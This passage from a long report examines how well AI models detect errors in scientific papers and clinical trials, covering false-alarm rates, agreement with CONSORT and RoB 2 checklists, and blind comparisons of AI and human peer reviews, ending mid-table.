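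| 50% | 475 | 9% | 22 |
| 20% | 190 | 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 95 | 34% | 6 |
| 5% | about 48 | 50% | 4 |
| 1% | about 10 | 83% | 2.4 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an expert who checks a flagged paper has an even chance of finding a serious error, which many editors would consider worth the time. At 20%, four out of five checks find no serious error. A 20% rate is plausible, since even the model with the fewest false alarms in Hamroun's study flagged 17.5% of the articles without planted flaws, though some of those flags may have been correct.

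Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. If the checker caught all 50 flawed trials instead of 48, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 20% to 21%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 34%. Yet most of the tests with planted errors measure detection much more carefully than false alarms, and Litvak did not measure false alarms at all.

The share of flawed papers matters just as much, and nobody knows it for trials. If 300 of the 1,000 trials had a serious error, two-thirds of the flags would be right even with a false-alarm rate of 20%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at about 20 per 10,000 papers published in 2022. With errors that rare, only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Most errors never lead to a retraction, so the true share for trials must lie somewhere between these two figures.

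Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving their 12 reviewing systems clean copies of the 30 papers as well as altered ones. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, and criticisms of the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. The team counted only clear allegations, not those that were tentative or open to interpretation. They used AI judges, short computer programs and algebra software to determine which allegations were wrong. The algebra checks came from SKEPTHICAL, one of the systems being tested.

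That 10% can't go straight into the table, because it seems to be a share of criticisms, not of papers. A review contains many criticisms, and each one is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a checker makes ten criticisms of a sound trial, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly alleging a serious error. If the chances are independent, the share of sound trials that it wrongly flags is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

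or 40%. To keep that share down to 5%, the chance for each criticism would have to be about 0.5%. A checker that looks very accurate on single criticisms may therefore still be a poor way to choose which papers to investigate.

One remedy, which Zhang and Abernethy suggest as a next step, is a second automated check before people review the flags. If a second model reread the 238 flagged trials, confirmed 95% of the correct flags and rejected 80% of the false ones, about 46 correct flags and 38 false alarms would remain. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 55%. This gain depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If it repeated the first model's mistakes on 80% of the false alarms, the share would reach only 23%. Different AI systems miss some of the same planted errors, and they may well share false alarms too.

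### True but trivial, and true depending on whom you ask

Some flags are correct but useless. The clearest figures come from mathematics, where a single counterexample refutes a theorem. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for counterexamples. After verification, the team graded each find as major, minor or "edge". A major error meant that a central claim needed reworking, and a minor one had a simple repair. The "edge" grade covered statements that were literally false but whose intention was clear. A hypothetical example is a theorem about "every whole number" that fails for zero, when any mathematician would see that it was meant for positive numbers.

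| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Saying that 64% of the earlier papers contained a false statement would be accurate but quite misleading, because only about one in eleven of the papers with a counterexample had a major error. Gehrunger's post doesn't mention whether people or models verified the counterexamples, which matters most for the 39 papers in the major group.

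The fall from 6.0% to 1.5% is based on only two papers with major errors in the later group, though at the old rate there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. The later papers may also contain more AI-generated arguments, in which errors could be harder for a model to spot. If the first explanation is right, later checks will find fewer major errors, and a larger share of their flags will be wrong. If a checker catches 96% of papers with a major error and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 55% of its flags would be correct at the old rate and about 22% at the new one.

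Other criticisms are debatable. Torrey called a claim in the 2015 astrophysics paper generous, but a stricter colleague might call it overstated. Trials raise many such questions. If 15% of the patients drop out, one expert may consider the result unreliable, while another may accept it because the dropouts were similar in both groups. Scoring such a criticism as a false alarm would understate the model's precision, but scoring it as a real error would treat one side's opinion as fact. It would be more honest to put these criticisms in a third category and report how many experts took each side.

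Experts also make mistakes when they check AI. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physics faculty and graduate researchers re-examine answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. Most of the cases they audited were caused by a faulty answer key, a grader error or an unclear question, not by a mistake in the model's answer. After they corrected the keys and fixed or removed the bad questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the physics part of one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

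*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which an agent and human auditors checked the same 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86% and disagreed on the other 48 or so. A third check found that both the agent and the auditors had made errors. So when an expert dismisses a report of a serious error, a second expert should sometimes check it too, which adds to the cost.

### The cost of checking

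A model can read a paper for a few cents, so the limit on mass checking is now how many of its reports experts have time to verify. Even at one hour per report, a specialist would need more than five months of full-time work to check the 872 astrophysics reports. Someone can add another thousand papers to such a search for very little money, but this creates more months of work for other people.

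The time needed to check a report varies widely, depending largely on how the model presents its finding. Castillo-Ramirez says that if someone tells him a lemma fails for $n = 2$ and shows why, he can verify it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. In the hypothetical example, an expert could check all 238 flagged trials in about 20 hours if each report took five minutes, but would need 476 hours if each took two hours. A false-alarm rate of 20% is tolerable in the first case but probably not in the second.

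Some errors in trials are quick to confirm. If a model flags a table that includes only 80 of the 100 patients assigned to the new drug, and gives the page, an editor can check this within minutes. Checking whether the comparison group got too low a dose of the older drug takes a specialist, and perhaps an hour with the earlier literature. Checking whether allocation was properly concealed may require writing to the researchers. Journals that want to screen many papers could therefore start with the errors that are quick to confirm, even if the slower ones are often more serious.

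The time a false alarm takes also depends on who checks it. Authors know their own paper and have the data, so they can dismiss a false alarm faster than anyone else. This is a good reason to run the check before submission, as Gehrunger recommends. Google has tried this with authors at two computer science conferences, and *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that its tool identified critical errors in their papers. But authors also have the strongest reason to dismiss a correct report, particularly one that would make the paper unpublishable. Castillo-Ramirez would like journals to offer an AI check at submission and have the referees examine any concrete objections.

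Confirming an error in a published paper doesn't mean that anyone will correct it. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts often know of mistakes that nobody has written down. He proposes attaching a public record to each paper, showing which mistakes people have reported, whether someone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them. If the record also kept reports that experts had rejected, another expert would not have to check the same false alarm after the next search.

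## AI checks of trials against standard checklists

Ordinary published trials don't come with a list of their errors, but reviewers do have standard checklists for them. A checklist has the same questions for every trial and allows only a few answers, so researchers can have trained people and AI models fill it in for the same papers and count how often their answers match. Most of these studies use either CONSORT, which covers whether a paper reports the required information, or the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, which covers whether the trial's design or conduct could have distorted the result. Models do fairly well when the paper states the answer and worse when the answer requires judgement. Trained people also disagree about these judgements, though, so the models' scores are hard to interpret.

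### Whether the paper states what it must

The 2010 version of CONSORT, which the studies below use, has 37 points. Two are easy to confuse. Item 8a requires authors to say how they generated the random sequence, and item 9 requires them to say how they hid the next assignment from whoever enrolled patients.

If the report of the blood pressure trial states only that a statistician generated the allocation list by computer, it satisfies item 8a but not item 9, because the list could have been posted where any doctor could read it. The answer for item 9 is then "non-compliant". If the report adds that staff enrolled each patient and then phoned a central office for the assignment, the answer is "compliant".

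In a test by He, Bian and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, models often wrongly quoted the sentence about the random list as evidence of concealment. The test covered 150 trials from 83 journals. Two trained methodologists independently checked each paper, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts marked about 70% of the 5,550 items compliant, 15% non-compliant and 15% not applicable. Sixteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, then did the same task. They included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

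A simple percentage of matching answers would flatter the models, since a program that marked every item compliant without reading anything would match the experts 70% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each assessor gives each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the program that marks everything compliant gets 0. By convention, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial.

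The best models in the test had a kappa of about 0.28. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts on 80.6% of items. That percentage would give a kappa of at least 0.36 if calculated over all 5,550 answers together, so the team probably averaged separate kappas for items or papers. Agreement with the experts was only fair by either method.

The models' main weakness was finding omissions. Their best F1 score for non-compliant items was 0.385, from GPT-5 mini. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and if the two were equal here, each would be 38.5%. The prompt may have made the weakness worse because it told the models to list only items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item a model forgot was counted as one it had judged compliant.

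Some of the models' "mistakes" are also debatable. CONSORT requires authors to explain why a trial ended or stopped early. Many papers don't mention early stopping, presumably because the trial ran as planned. He and colleagues counted these papers as non-compliant on this item, so models that answered "not applicable" lost marks. Another expert team, discussed below, recorded such cases as "no text to assess", so a model can't match both teams.

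The models in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, published in September 2026, disagreed most on the same item. Three models scored 20 immunology trials from 2015 and 2016, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1 point. GPT-4o gave the trials an average of 81% of the available points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. A journal that required at least 90% would have passed five of the 20 trials using GPT-4o's scores and none using the other two models' scores.

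Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background, objectives and main statistical methods. They disagreed most on items such as early stopping and losses after randomisation. No human scored these trials, so the study can't show which model was right, but an editor who switches models should not keep the same pass mark.

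Narrower questions seem to help. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits 83 items from CONSORT and SPIRIT, its counterpart for trial protocols, into 119 specific questions. For example, assessors tick whether a paper gives a drug's dose, frequency and duration, rather than deciding whether it describes the dosing adequately. In February 2026 the team used a small specialised model to pick out the relevant sentences and GPT-5 to answer the questions from them.

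On the six test papers that both experts had answered independently, GPT-5 agreed with the experts' final answers less than the experts agreed with each other (0.684 against 0.841). These are values of Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is steadier when one answer dominates. AC1 and kappa values aren't interchangeable. Part of the gap arose because the experts worked from sentences that people had selected. With the same sentences, the model reached 0.763. Six papers are very few, but this comparison is more direct than the one based on different sets of papers. In that one, the model's agreement with the experts was slightly higher than two experts' agreement with each other (0.796 against 0.782).

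Finding the right sentences was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5's F1 score was 0.476 when it answered from the full text, compared with 0.822 for the two-step method, though the full-text test covered only ten papers and ten questions.

### Whether the result could be distorted

An assessor using RoB 2 rates one result at a time, such as blood pressure after six months. The tool divides bias into five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. In each domain, the assessor answers a few "signalling questions" with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Fixed rules turn these answers into a domain rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is usually the same as the worst domain rating.

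Suppose the final blood pressure reading is missing for 20 of the 100 patients on the tablet and 5 of the 100 on the placebo. The questions about missing data are, in simplified form:

1. Are there data for nearly all patients? No, because 25 of the 200 readings are missing.
2. Is there evidence that the missing data did not bias the result? No, because the authors did not check.
3. Could a reading be missing because of what the patient's blood pressure was? Yes, since patients whose pressure stayed high may have given up on the tablet.
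4. Is it likely that this happened?

One assessor may know that tablets of this type often cause a cough, blame the cough for the dropouts and answer "probably no", which leads to a rating of "some concerns". Another may focus on the tablet group losing four times as many patients and answer "probably yes", which makes both the domain and the overall result high risk. Both have read the paper correctly. The paper could still be rated high risk even if it satisfied CONSORT in full by reporting the losses in each group and the reasons for them.

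Models have agreed poorly with people on risk-of-bias ratings. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models between March and May 2025, having registered their methods in advance. They used 100 trials with published RoB 2 ratings and another 100 that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1, the tool's simpler predecessor.

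| Model | Kappa with people, RoB 1 | Kappa with people, RoB 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

With RoB 2, the models were generally stricter than the human assessors. They also failed to find publicly available protocols, even when prompted to look and after correctly identifying the registration number. But this accounted for little of the disagreement, since overall agreement hardly changed when the team used the human rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing.

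Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, found the same strictness in o3, which they tested in spring 2025 on 50 trials from 50 different meta-analyses. They compared o3's ratings with those of the original meta-analysts and those of a new panel of three people who had not seen the original ratings. The panel rated 11 trials at high risk of bias overall. o3 and the meta-analysts each identified five of those 11, but o3 also rated 12 other trials high risk, compared with one for the meta-analysts. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told o3 to judge strictly by what the paper reported. The panel also looked up registry entries, which sometimes contained information missing from the papers.

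*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) compared o3-mini-high's ratings of 29 trials with those of Cochrane reviewers. The model assessed each trial twice in early 2025. In 55 of the 74 disagreements, it had extracted the same information as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion, and the other 19 came from differences in the information itself.

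Models also fail to follow the tool's rules. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for a person. It matched three trained reviewers on 83% of the signalling questions but only 74% of the domain ratings, partly because it sometimes ignored its own answers to the questions and chose a rating directly. When the researchers applied the official rules to those answers, accuracy in one domain rose from 55% to 95%. But the reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials behind those figures high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%.

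A separate team (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with newer models in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, using 626 published RoB 2 assessments of 201 trials. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts on 68% of domain ratings when it chose the rating itself and on 71% when software applied the rules to its answers. Using software raised accuracy from 37% to 58% for Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker open-weight model. Since the rules are simple to program, there is little reason to leave this step to a model, although using software lowered GPT 5.1's accuracy in two of the five domains.

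### How often trained people disagree

Experts do not always agree with one another, so a score of 71% is not necessarily poor. In a 2020 study cited in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026), experienced reviewers who applied RoB 2 independently had a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall rating and between 0.04 and 0.45 for individual domains. Agreed instructions help reviewers reach more consistent ratings. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which human kappa rose from −0.15, which is worse than chance, to 0.42 after the reviewers had a document on how to apply the tool.

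This limits what any test against human ratings can prove. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each assessor independently gives the right one 82% of the time. Two assessors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$$

The two assessors therefore match on 70% of questions. A model as good as they are would also match either of them 70% of the time, and a model that was never wrong would match them only 82% of the time. Nobody could tell from a 75% match rate whether the model was better than the assessors or had merely learned some of their habits.

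The 70% is realistic because it is how often members of Gandhi and colleagues' panel gave the same overall rating before discussing their differences. Discussion should remove some individual mistakes, but even the panel's final ratings matched the original authors' ratings for only 54% of trials. The model matched the panel for 46% and the original authors for 36%, so it did worse than the people, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the model's scores alone.

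The 2025 study by Huang and colleagues allows a similar comparison by domain, because Claude and the three reviewers rated trials that Cochrane had already rated. The tool's second domain has two versions, one for reviewers interested in the effect of being assigned a treatment and one for those interested in the effect of following it.

| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Cochrane | Three reviewers matched Cochrane |
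| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomisation | 75% | 80% |
| Deviations (effect of assignment) | 57.5% | 85% |
| Deviations (effect of following treatment) | 50% | 95% |
| Missing data | 70% | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Selective reporting | 74% | 77.5% |

Claude did as well as the human reviewers on measurement, and the two performed similarly on randomisation and selective reporting. Claude did far worse on deviations from the intended treatment, so disagreement among the human reviewers can't explain its low scores there.

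The human assessors disagreed about one trial because they used different evidence. A Cochrane review accepted that the trial had concealed its allocation, although the paper didn't mention it, because the trial was "conducted by an experienced investigator and clinical trial network". The three reviewers went by the text alone. Neither approach is careless, but a model has no basis for choosing between them unless the prompt specifies which one the reference assessors took. Other errors were clearly Claude's own. In one case, it quoted the paper's statement that a psychologist had made the randomisation list with a random-number function in Excel, then answered that the paper gave no information on the method.

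Reviewers agree more when the tool is simpler. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers applied RoB 1 and agreed on 149 of 161 ratings (93%). A small open-weight model that the team had trained for the task matched their final ratings about 74% of the time. Because the reviewers agreed so often, it is hard to attribute the gap between them and the model to inconsistent human ratings.

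Two clinicians then checked the model's ratings and the passages it quoted in support. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one. The first corrected 13 of 42 wrong ratings, which raised accuracy to 82%, and the second corrected 18 of 43, which raised it to 84.5%. Journals and review teams often plan to have a person check the AI's work, but in this test each clinician missed more than half of its mistakes.

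### Checks with a clear right answer

Models do much better on narrower tasks where anyone with the right documents should reach the same answer. One such task is checking whether researchers changed what they said they would measure. Ying, Vorland and colleagues compared the outcomes researchers registered before a trial with those in the registry's later results in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. If researchers in the blood pressure trial registered a reading at six months but later reported one at three, the time point has changed.

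In January 2025 the team ran three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, on 150 trials and took the answer that at least two of them gave. The models matched the old and new outcomes with 99.8% accuracy. They were 95% accurate on whether the time point had changed and 87% to 88% accurate on subtler matters, such as how the researchers measured the outcome or summarised it for each group. These figures are preliminary, and the human raters judged the models' answers without first producing their own, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

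Such changes are common. Of the 1,260 outcomes in the later versions, 428 were not in the original registration, and 199 of the original outcomes were gone. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, journal reviewers missed most changes to a trial's main outcome, so an automatic check could be very useful to editors. The models took about two minutes per trial, but people needed 27 minutes to check the answers.

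Some questions in statistical review also have clear answers. In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a long prompt with the formulas and rules for chi-squared tests, which compare proportions between groups. DeepSeek V3.2 then used the prompt to check 20 medical papers. It correctly judged whether the chosen test was suitable in 147 of 148 cases (kappa 0.976) and caught 25 of the 26 unsuitable choices.

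The model was less reliable at arithmetic, and sometimes copied the authors' figure instead of calculating its own. It also took longer than a statistician, at 407 seconds per paper compared with 374. During development, the team wanted the model to advise on which test to use for ordered categories, such as stages of a disease, where the best choice depends on what the researchers want to know. Its advice was so inconsistent that the team left those decisions to people.

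### Why planted errors give higher scores

Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors in Rust's experiment, while the best model in the largest RoB 2 test matched experts on 71% of ratings. The age of the models probably explains part of the difference. None of these checklist studies tested Opus 5.5 or any model in OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and most used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, particularly at finding omissions and following the rules.

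A larger reason is that reviewers agree on what counts as a planted error, since no competent reviewer would defend assigning patients to groups by date. But two good reviewers can disagree about whether 25 missing readings probably distorted a result, and then one of them will mark the model wrong whichever answer it gives.

The results also depend on the scoring, because kappa, unlike a detection rate, falls when a model flags too much. Three of the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested flagged 94% to 98% of the trials that people had rated as raising at least some concerns under RoB 2. By detection rate alone, they would look about as good as Opus 5.5 does on planted errors. But their kappas were between 0.06 and 0.12, because they also flagged most of the trials that people had rated low risk.

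## Blind comparisons of whole AI and human reviews

Besides finding errors, reviewers tell editors whether a paper matters and authors how to improve it. Several teams have therefore asked editors, scientists or another AI model to rate complete AI and human reviews of the same manuscripts. AI reviews received higher ratings on average in the two most detailed studies, but the medical studies had conflicting results.

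### Claude against well-paid experts

King and Worthington wanted the best human reviews they could get for their October 2026 paper, so they used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who don't see the authors' names and must write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

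The sample had 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. For each manuscript, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review using the instructions given to the human reviewers, and another using a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which. Using a judge from a different developer avoids one weakness of Rust's experiment, in which Claude models scored other Claude models.

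GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. A judge that chose at random would have given Claude a win in a quarter of the pairs. Turner (2026) writes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review overall every time. King and Worthington report that Claude's review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each of seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources.

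For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 read only the two reviews, so it couldn't check whether their criticisms were true. But when it also had the manuscript, it still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan, and it never preferred the human review in both orders of presentation.

Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten of the pairs, without knowing that either review came from an AI model. They chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements, as Turner notes. This is weaker evidence than 30 separate comparisons would be, because all three editors read the same ten pairs. The human reviews received four votes, so they won a majority in at most two pairs, and Claude won at least eight. If the two sides were equally good, Claude would win eight or more of the ten pairs about one time in 18.

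Judges might prefer a longer or more fluent review even if its content were no better. Turner writes that Claude kept its advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Claude made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate and cited no fabricated sources. This check did not measure how many of a paper's errors the reviewers missed.

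Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections that other researchers raised online: nearly all the papers were quantitative, an AI model drew up the areas for comparison, and the former editors were apparently not specialists in the papers' subjects. The objection about the areas seems the weakest, since most editors would agree that a review should cover methods and sources. The editors' lack of specialist knowledge is more serious, because a generalist can tell a clear review from a muddled one but may not know whether a criticism of an unfamiliar method is right. Erz still believes that AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and has used them on his own papers for several years.

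### Experts rate single criticisms

A preference for one review over another doesn't show which of its criticisms were good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists individually rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated criticisms of papers in their own subfields, which took 469 hours in total. Only 14 of the papers were in the health sciences.

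The human criticisms came from the journals' published review files. Three AI models reviewed the version of each manuscript posted before peer review. They could read the supplementary files and computer code and search the web, but the team blocked the publisher's sites so the models couldn't find the human reviews.

The experts first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

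| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Good on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The first column roughly measures precision, which the *BMJ* experiment did not measure for its human reviewers. The best human reviewer made fewer incorrect criticisms than any of the models, but the models' correct criticisms tended to be more important. In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant, but Claude's and Gemini's leads could easily be due to chance.

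This seems to contradict King and Worthington, who found that AI made fewer incorrect claims than people. The difference may be because King and Worthington tested a newer Claude model, or because Kim's team compared the models with the best of up to three reviewers. The experts who rated the criticisms also chose the best reviewer. The checks differed too, and a specialist may reject a criticism that describes the manuscript accurately but misunderstands the science.

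Despite its 60.0%, GPT-5.2 made fewer good criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers. Kim's team limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. A second expert rated 27 of the papers, bringing the total to 109 expert assessments. Across these, the top-rated humans received 544 ratings that were good on all three measures, or about 5.0 per assessment, and GPT-5.2 received 259, or about 2.4 per assessment.

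Kim and colleagues call the five-criticism limit a stricter bar for the AI models, but it may have raised the models' percentages, because a reviewer with a limit will normally leave out the weakest criticisms. However, when the team let its own reviewing tool, built on GPT-5.4, make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, the share of good ones did not fall. An AI judge rated the criticisms in that test, so the result doesn't settle the question.

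The comparison was probably not blind either, because the AI criticisms followed a fixed format, with a claim and then quoted evidence, and the experts also answered questions about how the AI reviewers compared with the humans. The models' advantage depends mainly on the ratings of significance, which were less reliable than the ratings of correctness. When two experts rated the same criticisms, they agreed on significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

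### What the experts disliked and liked

Kim and colleagues also used the experts' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

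The next most common complaint was that the models made harsh or irrelevant demands. In another 37 comments, experts pointed out that a model had reported something as missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' limited working memory. When the files are too long, the model summarises them and can lose details.

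The same thing could happen if a trial's authors described how they concealed allocation only in a long appendix. That false alarm would be quick to dismiss, because the authors could point to the page. An editor would find it harder to recognise a misplaced demand based on ignorance of the field.

The experts most often praised the models' attention to statistics and methods. They also praised the models for reading the authors' code, which revealed errthat nobody could have found from the manuscript alone. For one paper, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that the main text and the algorithm described a central formula inconsistently. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

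### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

An editor who replaces three human reviewers with three AI models may get three similar reviews. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare each criticism of a paper with every criticism from the paper's other reviewers. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. When both reviewers were human, 3.4% of the pairs of criticisms matched, compared with 20.9% when both were AI.

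This sixfold difference is partly due to the length of the reviews. A human review contained 8.8 criticisms on average and an AI review 4.2. The average number of matches that a single criticism has in another review is roughly the match rate times the length of that review:

$$\text{human: } 0.034 \times 8.8 \approx 0.30 \qquad \text{AI: } 0.209 \times 4.2 \approx 0.88$$

By this rough measure, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as people do, which is still a lot.

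A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human reviewer did (25.8%). So adding one AI review to a human panel adds about as much variety as adding one more person. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and experts judged 82% of those correct.

Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46.3% of a human reviewer's criticisms, although they commented on 83.0% of the same parts of the paper. An editor who relied on them alone would miss about half of each human reviewer's criticisms, but some would be no loss, since the experts rated fewer than half of even the best reviewer's criticisms good on all three measures. When Kim and colleagues counted only criticisms that met all three, the AI reviewers raised 59.2%.

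### Four medical comparisons

**BMJ submissions.** In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to compare five AI models with two human reviewers on each of 200 submissions to four BMJ journals. The team includes Sara Schroter, who led the *BMJ* experiment with planted errors. An experienced editor will rate each review from 1 to 5 on eight questions from the Review Quality Instrument, a standard questionnaire.

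The preliminary results cover only five submissions. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviews. They also averaged 3.72 against 1.80 for useful comments on writing and presentation, and 4.00 against 3.00 for constructiveness. The differences are large, but five papers and one rater provide weak evidence. It is also unclear from the published abstract whether the editor knew which reviews came from AI.

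Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (2026) found that the human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

**Cardiology manuscripts.** *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether a review would lead an editor to the right decision. The study used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted 20 and rejected 20. It compared 77 human reviews with a total of 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin, and two editors then scored them blind.

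The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews scored significantly higher in focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of recommendation, and slightly higher in understanding of the manuscript. The AI average is so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly have distinguished a good AI review from an excellent one.

The AI's recommendations were no better than those of the human reviewers, though. They matched the journal's decision on 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority recommendation of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of 32 (71.9%), excluding ties. Always recommending publication would have matched the journal's decision half the time.

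Zancanaro and colleagues describe the AI as "non-inferior" on this measure, but the sample is too small to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from the AI being about 26 percentage points worse than the human reviewers to 17 points better. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the editor had read their reviews before deciding. The journal's decision is also not a reliable standard for judging the reviews, since all the rejected manuscripts were eventually published.

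The largest medical study also has the most negative results for AI. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with 324 ophthalmologists on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts submitted to three journals. The human reviewers recommended rejection for 73% of the manuscripts, and each model did so for 2%.

Two observers rated how favourable the comments were without knowing who had written them. On a scale from −2 to +2, the human comments on manuscripts that the editor later rejected averaged −1.05, while GPT-4o's averaged −0.02 and Gemini's 0.24. The models' comments were rated about the same for manuscripts that the editor accepted and those he rejected.

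The observers rated the reviews of 200 of the manuscripts in four categories of quality, and the human reviews also scored higher in all four. For critical analysis, the human reviews averaged 2.81 out of 3, compared with 1.71 for GPT-4o's and 0.71 for Gemini's. The models often made the same comments on different manuscripts. GPT-4o mentioned novelty in 75% of its reviews and sample size in 60%. In one case, the human reviewers rejected a manuscript on a new surgical technique, largely because the technique added cost without a clear advantage over the usual one, while the AI recommended accepting the manuscript.

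### Why the medical studies disagree

| Study | AI models | Manuscripts | What earned a high score | Better reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
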